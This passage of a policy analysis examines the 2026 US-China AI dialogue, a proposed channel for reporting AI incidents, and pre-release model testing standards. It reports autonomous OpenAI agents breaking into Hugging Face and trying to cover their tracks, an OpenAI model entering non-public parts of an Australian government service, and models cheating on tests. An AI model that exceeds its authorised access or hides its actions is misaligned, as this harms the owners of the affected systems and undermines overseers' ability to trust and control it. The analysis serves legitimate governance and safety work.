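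The Chinese list makes firmer commitments on trade than on AI. Its fifth item, on trade, names a Board of Trade, specifies $30 billion in reciprocal tariff cuts, and records that the presidents gave instructions to carry out what their teams had agreed. AI is the seventh item, and it comes with no new body, figure or instruction. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the summit produced no major breakthroughs. It also quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". That seems right about trade, where the Board had started work that week, but the AI institution was still mostly a name, and the two sides used different names for it.

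The naming dispute stems partly from Trump's dislike of the word "artificial", which he thinks makes intelligence sound "fake", according to IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Four days after publishing the September text, he signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order presents this as the start of "the era of super intelligence". China has not publicly confirmed that Xi agreed to the change, and its own text uses "AI" throughout.

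The American term could still cause confusion. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds people at almost everything, but the American government now uses nearly the same word for AI as a whole. An official who reports an "SI incident" might mean that a customer-service bot has leaked records. Someone who knows only the older meaning could assume that the dialogue covers future systems but not today's models. A short definition in a joint document would fix this, but there is no joint document. Other countries would also have to translate any American draft back into the vocabulary that the United Nations and the ISO/IEC committee already use.

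### The November round and Shenzhen

Both texts indicated that the next exchange would be in November. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said that the United States and China had launched a new dialogue on AI, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He could have been referring to a meeting that had just taken place or repeating the news from September.

It is unclear whether officials held a separate working session that month. In September IANS, drawing on the South Korean agency Yonhap, said the "next exchange" probably meant the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the two governments kept their promise on November 19, when Trump and Xi discussed AI at the Asia-Pacific summit there. If they had promised a meeting of officials, there is little public evidence that it took place. Reuters' account of Bessent's interview on November 20, carried by AsiaOne,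 does not mention one. Bessent was listing the trip's achievements and had good reason to include a successful round, but he may have left it out, or officials may have met without announcing it.

Trump and Xi held hands and briefly hugged in Shenzhen, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). They were far apart on AI governance. Trump opposed global regulation, warning that it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi also wanted the two countries to address AI security risks together, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

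Yet Trump also said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further and reports an agreement to establish them. That report deserves some caution because BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and it also reports that the leaders agreed to maintain their trade truce, which Reuters treated as still undecided a day later. Neither government has published a list of guardrails.

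Trump may mean that he rejects rules made by the United Nations but would accept a few limits agreed privately with China, which would reconcile his two remarks. But his objection was that regulation slows innovation, and a limit agreed with Xi would slow American developers as much as the same limit agreed with everyone. Xi's position is easier to state but not much more definite. In its account of the meeting, China calls for AI to be "always under human control", a standard almost any developer would claim to meet already. It would become a guardrail only if the two governments specified what developers must do, such as showing before release that operators can shut a model down.

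The two governments have committed themselves to some points much more firmly than others. Both have put the exchange of views and the incident channel in writing, but only the White House has written that the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence". Neither September text mentions the exchange of testing practices, which is known only from what officials have said. Trump used the phrase "joint guardrails" in speech, and China's own account includes the principle of human control that Xi prefers. Bessent also raised his protocol on non-state actors only in speech, and the September texts contain no equivalent. The closest statement is Xi's remark to Trump, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, that the two sides should guard together against "misuse or malicious use".

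Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit Trump is hosting at his golf club near Miami. Reuters expects them to discuss the unfinished tariff cuts and the trade truce, and does not mention AI among the business left over from Shenzhen. Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so the other leaders probably won't discuss it seriously either.

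### How much the dialogue should attempt

Experts in both countries mostly agree that the two governments should talk about AI, but they disagree about how much the talks should try to settle. The meetings so far provide some evidence on that question.

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, two American analysts of technology policy, want a modest technical exchange without negotiation. Specialists could then compare notes without either government having to give anything up, and a quarrel over chips or Taiwan would disrupt less. In the September texts, the governments follow this advice on paper by promising only to exchange views, but trade negotiators rather than specialists have led the talks. The incident channel also goes beyond the advice because it requires some negotiation. The governments must first agree on what counts as an incident and how quickly to report it, and each will want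 terms that don't embarrass it.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, made a similar case just before the Beijing summit. She considered a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommended focusing on narrow issues where both countries clearly share a risk, such as an AI malfunction that the other side mistakes for a deliberate attack. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue*, she suggested exchanges on evaluating models, joint or parallel AI emergency exercises, discussion of terms and risk frameworks, and a way to communicate about incidents.

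Her approach has held up better than the others. The incident channel is the most concrete item the two governments have agreed to in writing, and the narrowest they discussed. Bessent's protocol was much more ambitious and has disappeared from public discussion. Her other proposals have made less progress. The governments have announced no exercises, and on terminology they have arguably gone backwards. BigGo Finance reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen with great interest, but without discussing what it means.

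Cai Cuihong, deputy director of Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, worries more about the terms of China's participation. She first wants reciprocity, with the two sides exchanging incident reports, evaluation methods and red-teaming results. She says China would not accept "being folded passively" into review or compliance frameworks that the United States alone defines. She also wants the scope limited to high-risk matters such as cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and loss of control, so that AI security doesn't become an excuse to restrict civilian AI or open-source models. Finally, she wants the Global South included so that AI governance doesn't become a closed club of technological powers.

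The September texts meet the first condition almost perfectly, since each government makes the same promises in nearly the same words. They don't meet the second, because "risks and benefits" could cover anything from bioweapons to unemployment, and a dialogue with no limits can easily turn into an exchange of complaints, as the one in Geneva largely did. Cai's warning about open-source models may help explain what happened to Bessent's protocol, because stopping the spread of powerful models would have meant restricting the releases she wants to protect. No public record shows that China rejected the protocol on those grounds, but it would have been a natural point of disagreement. The dialogue doesn't meet Cai's third condition either, since no other country takes part.

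Some Americans object more fundamentally that the talks help China or would end up constraining only the United States. Trump came close to this view in September, when he called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" meant to give China an advantage. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for stricter regulation and for cooperation with China to make it work. Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused him of "fearmongering" to give the United States the advantage.

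Nothing agreed so far supports the American objection. The September texts constrain nobody, and the talks have not brought China any obvious relief from chip restrictions, which Washington tightened again just before Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. There is no visible sign that American negotiators have softened their position to keep the talks going. The restrictions may instead be putting pressure on the talks. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' warnings that the new chip restrictions could test the détente itself.

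The objection is stronger against agreements that the two countries might make later. If both promised to delay certain releases, American journalists, courts and employees would probably expose an American company that broke the promise, while a Chinese violation might stay hidden for months. But the promise would be more likely to have the force of law in China. Which effect would be larger depends on how well each government could observe the other, so the objection supports better verification before any agreement on restraint. It is a weak reason to refuse an incident channel, which would help Washington even if only Beijing used it.

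Singer goes furthest, arguing that the two countries should build a foundation for other countries. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, reaches much the same conclusion. It argues that loss of control over AI could set off nuclear, biological and financial crises, and that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to bring the world to an effective framework. Cai would presumably accept this diagnosis but object to two countries drafting rules for everyone else.

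Washington's stated policy is a more immediate obstacle than Cai's objection. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, welcomed the dialogue in September but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also said that the United States rejects any attempt to build "a globalist scheme of control". Trump's remarks in Shenzhen and the American request to the G20 fit this policy. For now, the US government doesn't want the dialogue to become what Singer hopes for.

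This rules out the diplomatic route for now, at least with American sponsorship, but leaves the others open. If the two governments agreed on a common way to test models, companies could apply it to everything they sell abroad, and China could promote it through WAICO, without Washington calling it global governance. The harder problem is that the dialogue has little content for other countries to copy. A ministry in Accra that wanted to follow the American and Chinese example today would find two governments that exchange views and intend to set up a telephone line.

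## The channel for reporting AI incidents

The incident channel is supposed to keep an accident from looking like an attack. If an American model broke into computers in Shanghai, Washington would explain what had happened before Chinese security officials settled on their own explanation. Beijing would do the same for a Chinese model. Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua researcher, told Lim and Kok that such a system doesn't require the two countries to trust each other first, because it rests on vulnerabilities that both have. That is plausible for setting up the channel, but using it is harder because a government has to admit to a rival that one of its country's models has gone wrong.

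Bessent proposed the channel to He Lifeng in New York on September 20, as a way to report AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Beijing had not said by the next day whether it accepted, and that chip export controls stayed out of the talks. Beijing agreed within days. In a November 10 speech, summarized in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent paired the channel with an exchange of testing methods. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent now described the channel as a direct way for either government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models.

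Bessent's September and November descriptions cover different events. If a criminal downloaded a Chinese open-weight model and used it to shut down hospitals in Ohio, that would threaten American security, but Beijing would probably learn about it from the news and have nothing to report. If an American agent accidentally accessed a private website in Chengdu, that would involve an American model but hardly threaten anyone's security. The governments have to decide whether the harm or the model's origin triggers a warning.

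They have left most other questions open too. EconoTimes points out that public materials don't identify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Neither government has published a deadline for a warning.

### What a working system needs

Governments have solved a similar problem with nuclear accidents. The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on April 26, 1986, and the Soviet Union announced the accident almost three days later, after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Within five months, governments negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The United States and China are both parties to the convention.

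| | 1986 nuclear convention | AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | An accident whose radioactive release crosses, or may cross, a border and could matter for another state's safety | An "AI incident" or "SI incident", with no definition |
| **Speed** | "Forthwith" | Swift, according to Bessent; no deadline |
| **Content** | Time, place, nature, likely cause, expected course, protective measures | Not public |
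| **Contacts** | One in each state and one at the IAEA, available at all hours | Not public |
| **After the warning** | The sender updates it and answers questions promptly, as far as practicable | Not public |
| **Secrets** | The sender can give information in confidence; reporting of weapons accidents is voluntary | Not public |
| **Exercises** | The IAEA runs regular drills | None announced |

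The contact point may be the hardest element for Washington to settle. CAISI is one candidate, but the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, may know more about models. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls it the only federal agency with the staff and skills to red-team the top models. Lim and Kok report that the NSA was also one of three agencies that accused six Chinese companies on September 8 of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. A Chinese duty officer would therefore have good reason to doubt the NSA's reassurances.

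The trade negotiators who run the talks meet fairly often, but an incident could easily start outside working hours. A small desk in each capital might work better, passing on messages from whichever agency has the facts. Washington and Moscow opened such desks, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, in 1988 and staffed them around the clock to exchange arms control notifications in fixed formats.

Severity classes would determine how fast that desk had to act. The IAEA rates nuclear events on a seven-level scale, mainly to explain them to the public. An AI scale could be much simpler. A model that misbehaved only inside its developer's own systems would require no warning. If it had entered outside systems and the developer had stopped it, the government might have a day to report. If it was still running, or nobody could say whether it was, the deadline might be an hour. These deadlines are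 only illustrative, but a scale like this would spare officials from arguing about definitions during an emergency.

A fixed message format would also limit what each side gives away. Under the nuclear convention, governments report where the radiation is going and how to protect people from it, which they can do without revealing the reactor's blueprints. An AI warning could likewise cover the affected systems, the time, and whether the model has stopped, but leave out the model's parameters and the method of attack. Agreeing on the translation in advance would help, particularly because the two governments use different names for the technology.

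Even with a good reporting format, a government may still choose not to report an incident. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and no state admitted releasing it. Scientists traced the probable source to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility. Other countries could at least measure the ruthenium in their own air, whereas a runaway AI agent might leave no trace that a foreign government could recognize.

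### Why crisis lines go unanswered

The American and Soviet governments set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages took about twelve hours to reach Washington and be decoded. The line opened on August 30, 1963, with teleprinters instead of telephones, partly because a spoken exchange between leaders can lead to mistranslation and hasty replies. Each side wrote in its own language. Operators sent test messages every hour to find faults before a crisis. Each government made its own random key tapes for the encryption, so the two could share a secure line without revealing how their secret codes worked.

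The hotline proved useful on June 8, 1967, during the Six-Day War, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and the US Navy sent carrier aircraft toward it. Soviet forces nearby could see the planes but could not know their orders. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Premier Alexei Kosygin that the planes were going only to investigate. An AI warning would serve much the same purpose.

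The record between Washington and Beijing is much worse. In 1998, the two countries agreed to set up a direct line between their presidents. On May 7, 1999, American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. Lim and Kok write that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts afterward. President Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call until May 14.

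The defense ministries opened their own telephone link in 2008. Kurt Campbell, then the top White House official for Asia, said in 2021 that American calls to a Chinese hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. On February 4, 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. That same day, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, later saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call. High-level military contacts resumed only after Biden and Xi met that November.

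Chinese officers have left crisis calls unanswered because of policy, not faulty equipment. They generally can't discuss a crisis with foreigners until the leadership has decided on a position, which may take days. Refusing a call is also a form of protest, as China's explanation in 2023 made fairly clear. Some Chinese strategists object to dependable crisis lines themselves, because they think such lines encourage American forces to take more risks near China.

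These objections apply more to telephone calls than to written warnings. A leader who answers the phone has to respond, while a duty officer can file a one-page notice without committing anyone to anything. The AI channel would be more robust if each government promised to send and read messages and left conversation optional.

But the balloon is an awkward precedent even for written notices. It resembles a stray AI agent more closely than the embassy bombing does, because it entered another country and its owner called this an accident. The Pentagon had already announced the balloon's presence when China said it was a civilian weather airship blown off course. By then most Americans had concluded that it was spying. A warning the day before might not have convinced them, but it would have been much harder to dismiss.

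### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a swarm of 700 autonomous OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. Washington and Beijing had not yet agreed on a reporting channel, but the hack illustrates what reports such a channel might have carried. The sequence below is a reconstruction based on who held which records.

Hugging Face could see the attack first, but it did not know who was behind it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later told the UN Security Council that his team tried to defend itself with closed American models, whose safeguards blocked the requests. The team turned to an open model from China instead, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). If Hugging Face had called the US government at this stage, officials would have known only that an unidentified attacker was inside an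 important software platform, and Beijing could have done little with that information.

OpenAI held the decisive records. By matching its agents' logs to the intrusion, the company could establish that the agents were its own, what task they had been pursuing, and whether they were still running. Until OpenAI shared this information, Washington could not have confidently described the event as an accident. Even if the two governments agreed to report incidents within an hour, a report could therefore be days late if the company involved was slow to share what it knew. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at RSIS in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the system lacks private-sector involvement, and this case supports his point.

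With OpenAI's records, Washington could have sent Beijing a useful first notice of about a page. The notice could have said that an American company's agents had entered Hugging Face without permission and that no government had directed them. It could also have said when the agents started and whether they had stopped, and listed the network addresses they used so that Chinese companies could search their own logs. Many of those companies publish models on Hugging Face and would have wanted to check whether anyone had altered their files. Washington could have withheld details of the flaws the agents exploited until Hugging Face had fixed them. A second notice, days later, could have covered the cause.

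If Beijing had received no notice and its analysts had found some of the same traffic in a Chinese company's accounts, they would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders working at machine speed from American servers. The agents also tried to cover their tracks, according to a Straits Times headline that Lim and Kok link to. Few accidents look like that, so an analyst could reasonably have suspected an American intelligence operation. Similarly, an American investigator who noticed only that a Chinese model was active on Hugging Face's side might have suspected China.

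A government that had launched a real attack could also call it an accident, so a notice would not settle the matter. Its value depends on how much an attacker would risk by sending a false one. An analyst might initially consider accident and attack equally likely. She might also believe that Washington would send an early notice with checkable addresses after 80% of accidents but only 10% of attacks, since those addresses would expose its operation. If a notice arrives, the probability of an accident rises from 50% to about 89% (0.8 divided by 0.8 + 0.1). If none arrives, it falls to about 18% (0.2 divided by 0.2 + 0.9).

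So a channel makes silence look worse, because without one the analyst would learn nothing from Washington's silence and would stay at 50%. This effect gives both governments a good reason to report promptly, but it is dangerous when a government is silent because it doesn't yet know about an incident. The governments could reduce the danger by requiring developers to report to them quickly and letting either side use the channel to ask questions as well as send warnings.

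It isn't clear that the Hugging Face break-in would have qualified. It was a serious incident involving an American company's models, so it fits Bessent's November description. His September description would require a threat to Chinese national security, and it is much more debatable whether an attack on a private platform posed one. The case supports Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cited by EconoTimes, that the two countries lack shared criteria for deciding when an incident warrants notice, so either could mistake a technical event for an attack.

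### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

The Hugging Face case is fairly easy, because Washington would have lost little by explaining it. On December 5, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced a discovery that would be much harder to share. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and exact dates of discovery.

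VandeHei reports that the companies and the administration had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. The government asked the companies to pause this line of work, but it is unclear whether all of them did. On December 2 the NSA publicly urged faster upgrades to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect the American post-quantum standards.

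Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said on December 3 that the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). There is no public sign that Washington gave Beijing a similar warning. Officials could have done so confidentially, but their reported worries make this unlikely. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN covered the American public announcements on December 4 in *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (2026).

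VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. Even a vague warning would have helped China make that progress, because a mathematician who knows that a weakness exists, and roughly where, can search with far more confidence than one who suspects there is nothing to find. Whitehouse didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and thought it would remain "the domain of national security". China's government is one of the few actors that fit that description, so a warning to Beijing would have gone to one of the most likely attackers.

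Washington may also have had a less defensive motive. The NSA collects foreign communications, and a weakness that Chinese ministries haven't fixed could help it do so. No official has given this as a reason, and nobody has said publicly whether China uses any of the affected algorithms. But Beijing would surely suspect this motive, as Washington would if China had made the discovery.

There is a case for telling China anyway. Chinese banks hold a lot of foreign money, so a collapse of trust in their security would hurt Americans too. Secrecy may also not delay adversaries for long. The companies note that laboratories outside the United States are doing research too, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Withholding the technical details still seems reasonable, at least until the most important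 systems have moved to newer encryption.

Washington could have sent something much smaller, such as an advance copy of the NSA's public warning with a contact for questions. That would have revealed only what Beijing would read within hours anyway. It might have helped that week, when mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the threat was (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay 2026, *The world is not ending*). But Chinese officials would care most about whether the NSA could already read their messages, and the warning and contact could not have answered that.

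The two governments would probably do better to explicitly exclude such discoveries from the incident channel. Nothing had gone out of control, and no government will reliably tell a rival about a possible weapon. If the rules appeared to require such disclosures, each failure to report would look like a breach and weaken confidence in the warnings about real accidents, where both sides have more to gain from being candid.

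### Opening the channel to other countries

Other governments already need such warnings. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes. Australia, as a close American ally, would probably be notified of such an incident, but a government in Africa or South Asia that discovered the same kind of intrusion might have no one to ask about it.

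Several proposals go wider than the US-China channel. At the Security Council on September 23, Amodei called for a global alert system, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for fast, shared incident reporting. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that OpenAI also urged governments worldwide and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities. The Institute for Security and Technology has a project called CATALINK to build a resilient global system for crisis communications. The institute also published *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), on the need for Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking. None of these proposals would simply add other states to the channel that Trump and Xi agreed on.

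According to Roytburg, Amodei would start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then add verification, and only then the alert system. The nuclear precedent suggests that alerts needn't come last. Within months of Chernobyl, states agreed to report nuclear accidents without first agreeing on how to inspect one another's reactors for safety.

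The hotline spread differently, through separate bilateral deals without a treaty or a central office. France set up its own line to Moscow in 1966, and Britain did so in 1967. India or Brazil could copy the AI channel in the same way if Washington and Beijing published their message format and severity classes. But twenty countries would need 190 lines to connect every pair, while a central office would need only 20.

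The United Nations already has part of such an office. Since 2024 it has run a directory of national contacts for cyber incidents. More than a hundred states have joined, and the UN sends them test messages to check that somebody replies. Adding an AI section would cost little. Washington could accept a contact list despite its objection to "global governance", because a list sets no rules for developers, but it has shown no interest so far. WAICO could offer its members a similar list without American consent, but that list would be of limited use for incidents involving American models, because OpenAI and Washington would hold the records.

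## Testing models before release

The incident channel would be used only after something had gone wrong. Testing a model before release could prevent some of those incidents, and it is the most plausible subject for a shared US-China standard. Developers in both countries already test their models, so a common method would not require either side to slow down. As in the coordination game with methods A and B, neither side would gain much by dropping a method that both had adopted. Bessent expects an exchange of testing practices, but neither government has published what it would contribute.

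### From a threat to a safeguard

A testing standard starts with a specific threat, because nobody can test whether a model is "dangerous" in general. For example, if the threat is a criminal with little training who wants to shut down a hospital's computers, testers need tasks that resemble that crime. These can be small, such as turning a known software flaw into a working attack, or they can be whole simulated networks like The Last Ones. The tasks never match the real crime perfectly. UK AISI and CAISI acknowledge that The Last Ones has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers deliberately built in. They conclude that a model that completes it can attack a small, weakly defended company, but the test doesn't show how well the model would do against a large bank.

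Testers can't let a model help someone make a real biological weapon, so they often measure uplift, or how much better people perform with the model than without it. They might give two randomly chosen groups of volunteers the same harmless laboratory task and let only one group use the model. NIST, the US standards institute, opened its draft guide to uplift testing, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment until February 22, 2027. Benchmarks are cheaper to run than studies with volunteers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark Scale AI designed to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry.

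The standard also has to specify how hard testers should try to draw out a model's abilities, which is called elicitation. An attacker will give the model tools, time and repeated attempts, so a tester who gives it none of these will underestimate the danger. Testers switch off safeguards where they can, connect the model to software that lets it run commands, and set a budget of tokens and attempts. They also have to watch for cheating, such as a model looking up the solution online.

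If a model's score crosses the capability threshold, the developer might block requests for help with attacks, sell only to vetted customers, or guard the model's parameters more closely. Developers also test unfinished versions during training, so the threshold can affect a model long before release. If the score is rising fast, they can prepare safeguards early or drop hazardous biology papers from the training data. If they wait until the final month to test, they have time for little besides adding new filters.

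Somebody must also decide who sees the test results. The developer needs enough detail to fix problems, and a government needs enough to warn hospitals and banks. Publishing the results in full would let outsiders check the testing, but criminals could use them to choose a model.

### What Washington asks for

CAISI is the main American body for unclassified tests. The administration had renamed it by October 2026. Its current mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate advanced models, according to Asia Society. A developer that disliked the findings could still release its model.

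Trump added a second process, for cyberattack skills only, in his June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The director of the NSA consults other officials and uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). Participation is voluntary, and Trump specified that this part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing.

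The details of the US testing framework are still secret. Officials finalized it in August, but the White House had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents. The administration can hardly offer Beijing a testing method that it withholds from the American public, so for now only CAISI's unclassified work is available for an exchange.

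The government can restrict a model. Asia Society reports that in June the Commerce Department used export rules to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, out of concern that foreign adversaries could get around its safeguards. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, calls this use of export controls a de facto licensing regime. That is partly right, but under a licensing regime applicants would normally know what they have to do to pass. Testing is voluntary for American developers, and no published rule links the test to restrictions like this one.

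Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the Trump administration in October to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026).

### What Beijing asks for

China already requires a check before release, but designed it for a different danger. Companies must register a generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering it to the public. The CAC also requires a security assessment from developers of the underlying models.

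The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set out the assessment's requirements in a 2024 document, which a national standard replaced in November 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks, most of them concerning content, such as subversion, discrimination and infringement of others' rights. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a random sample of at least 1,000, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate sample of questions that it ought to refuse. China has therefore published the kind of numerical threshold that Washington keeps classified, but a model could easily meet it and still be able to hack into a hospital's computer systems.

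Chinese institutions have written about the most serious risks mainly in documents without legal force. TC260 and the country's computer emergency response center issued version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on September 15, 2025, under the CAC's guidance. It covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It grades risk by how intelligent a system is, the setting in which people use it, and how widely they use it. These factors are sensible, but the framework doesn't tie them to test scores, so two assessors could easily give the same model different grades.

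Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, published a more testable framework in July 2025 with two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards and a more controlled release, while a red line calls for the developer to stop.

| | Risks covered | Threshold | What follows | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
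| **US: CAISI agreements** | Cyber, biological, chemical | None published | The developer can act on the findings | Voluntary |
| **US: June 2026 order** | Advanced cyber skills | Classified; the NSA director decides | Up to 30 days of government access | Voluntary |
| **China: service registration** | Mainly content | 90% acceptable answers; 95% refusals on a separate sample | No public launch without registration | Binding |
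| **China: Framework 2.0** | Cyber, nuclear, biological, chemical, loss of control and others | Risk grades without test scores | More precautions at higher grades | Guidance |
| **China: Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI** | Cyber, biological, manipulation, loss of control | Yellow and red lines | More safeguards at yellow, a halt at red | Voluntary |

The two countries' lists overlap on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, which would be the natural places to start. Asia Society thinks nuclear, biological and chemical risks may be the easiest early topic to make progress on, since neither government wants third parties to gain these abilities. Cyberattacks are more sensitive because each country accuses the other of carrying them out.

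Companies may be ahead of both governments. When the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it withheld the parameters for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It also published the model's score on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University that UK AISI and CAISI had used on Kimi K3 the month before. Laboratories in China, Britain and the United States were using a common test before any diplomat had proposed it.

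### Those who can test and those who can decide

Asia Society argues that both countries suffer from an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people who know how to test frontier models aren't the officials who might stop a release. CAISI, for example, has the US government's largest pool of testing expertise but little political protection. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. The pause can't have lasted long for Chinese models, because CAISI published a 21-page assessment of one on July 8.

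In China, the CAC can keep a service off the market but has no specialist unit for frontier risks, and Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has testers, lacks regulatory power. The CnAISDA network doesn't test models itself, although several members do. Asia Society also finds no sign that Chinese testers work as closely with their country's developers as CAISI does with American ones.

The argument fits China better than the United States. The NSA has skilled testers, and Trump has now given its director the authority to decide which models are covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes almost the opposite complaint, that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The federation proposes that federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess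 models independently, while the agencies keep the final decision.

That proposal suggests the gap is less of a problem than it sounds. Regulators often rely on tests run by others. For example, private laboratories test encryption products, and the government decides whether to accept the results. But regulators need a rule for which result leads to which decision, and neither country has published one for the most serious risks.

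China might find it easier to write such a rule because it already reviews models' content before release, and MacCarthy thinks Beijing could easily adapt that review to restrict models for safety reasons. The legal change would probably be easy, since the CAC could ask for another test report. The technical work would be harder, because someone who grades answers about politics can't necessarily run a simulated network for 20 hours and work out why an agent failed. The CAC would have to rely on institutions like Shanghai AI Laboratory for those skills.

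Choosing counterparts for the talks is awkward too. Beijing has little reason to trust the NSA. CAISI is a better choice, but its mandate includes assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. On the Chinese side, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is on a US trade blacklist. Asia Society says that American officials, including those from CAISI, have so far not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers. The Treasury is less of an outsider than it looks, because Trump's June order made it jointly responsible for designing the voluntary framework. Bessent therefore has a formal role in testing policy as well as in the talks.

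### One model, two results

Even if the two countries agreed on a threshold, they could disagree about which models had crossed it. Suppose they decide that extra safeguards apply to any model that solves at least half of 50 cyberattack tasks. A laboratory in Maryland lets a model try each task once, and it solves 20 (40%). A laboratory in Shanghai gives the same model several attempts at each task and counts any success, and it solves 30 (60%). The model would need extra safeguards based on the Shanghai result but not the Maryland one.

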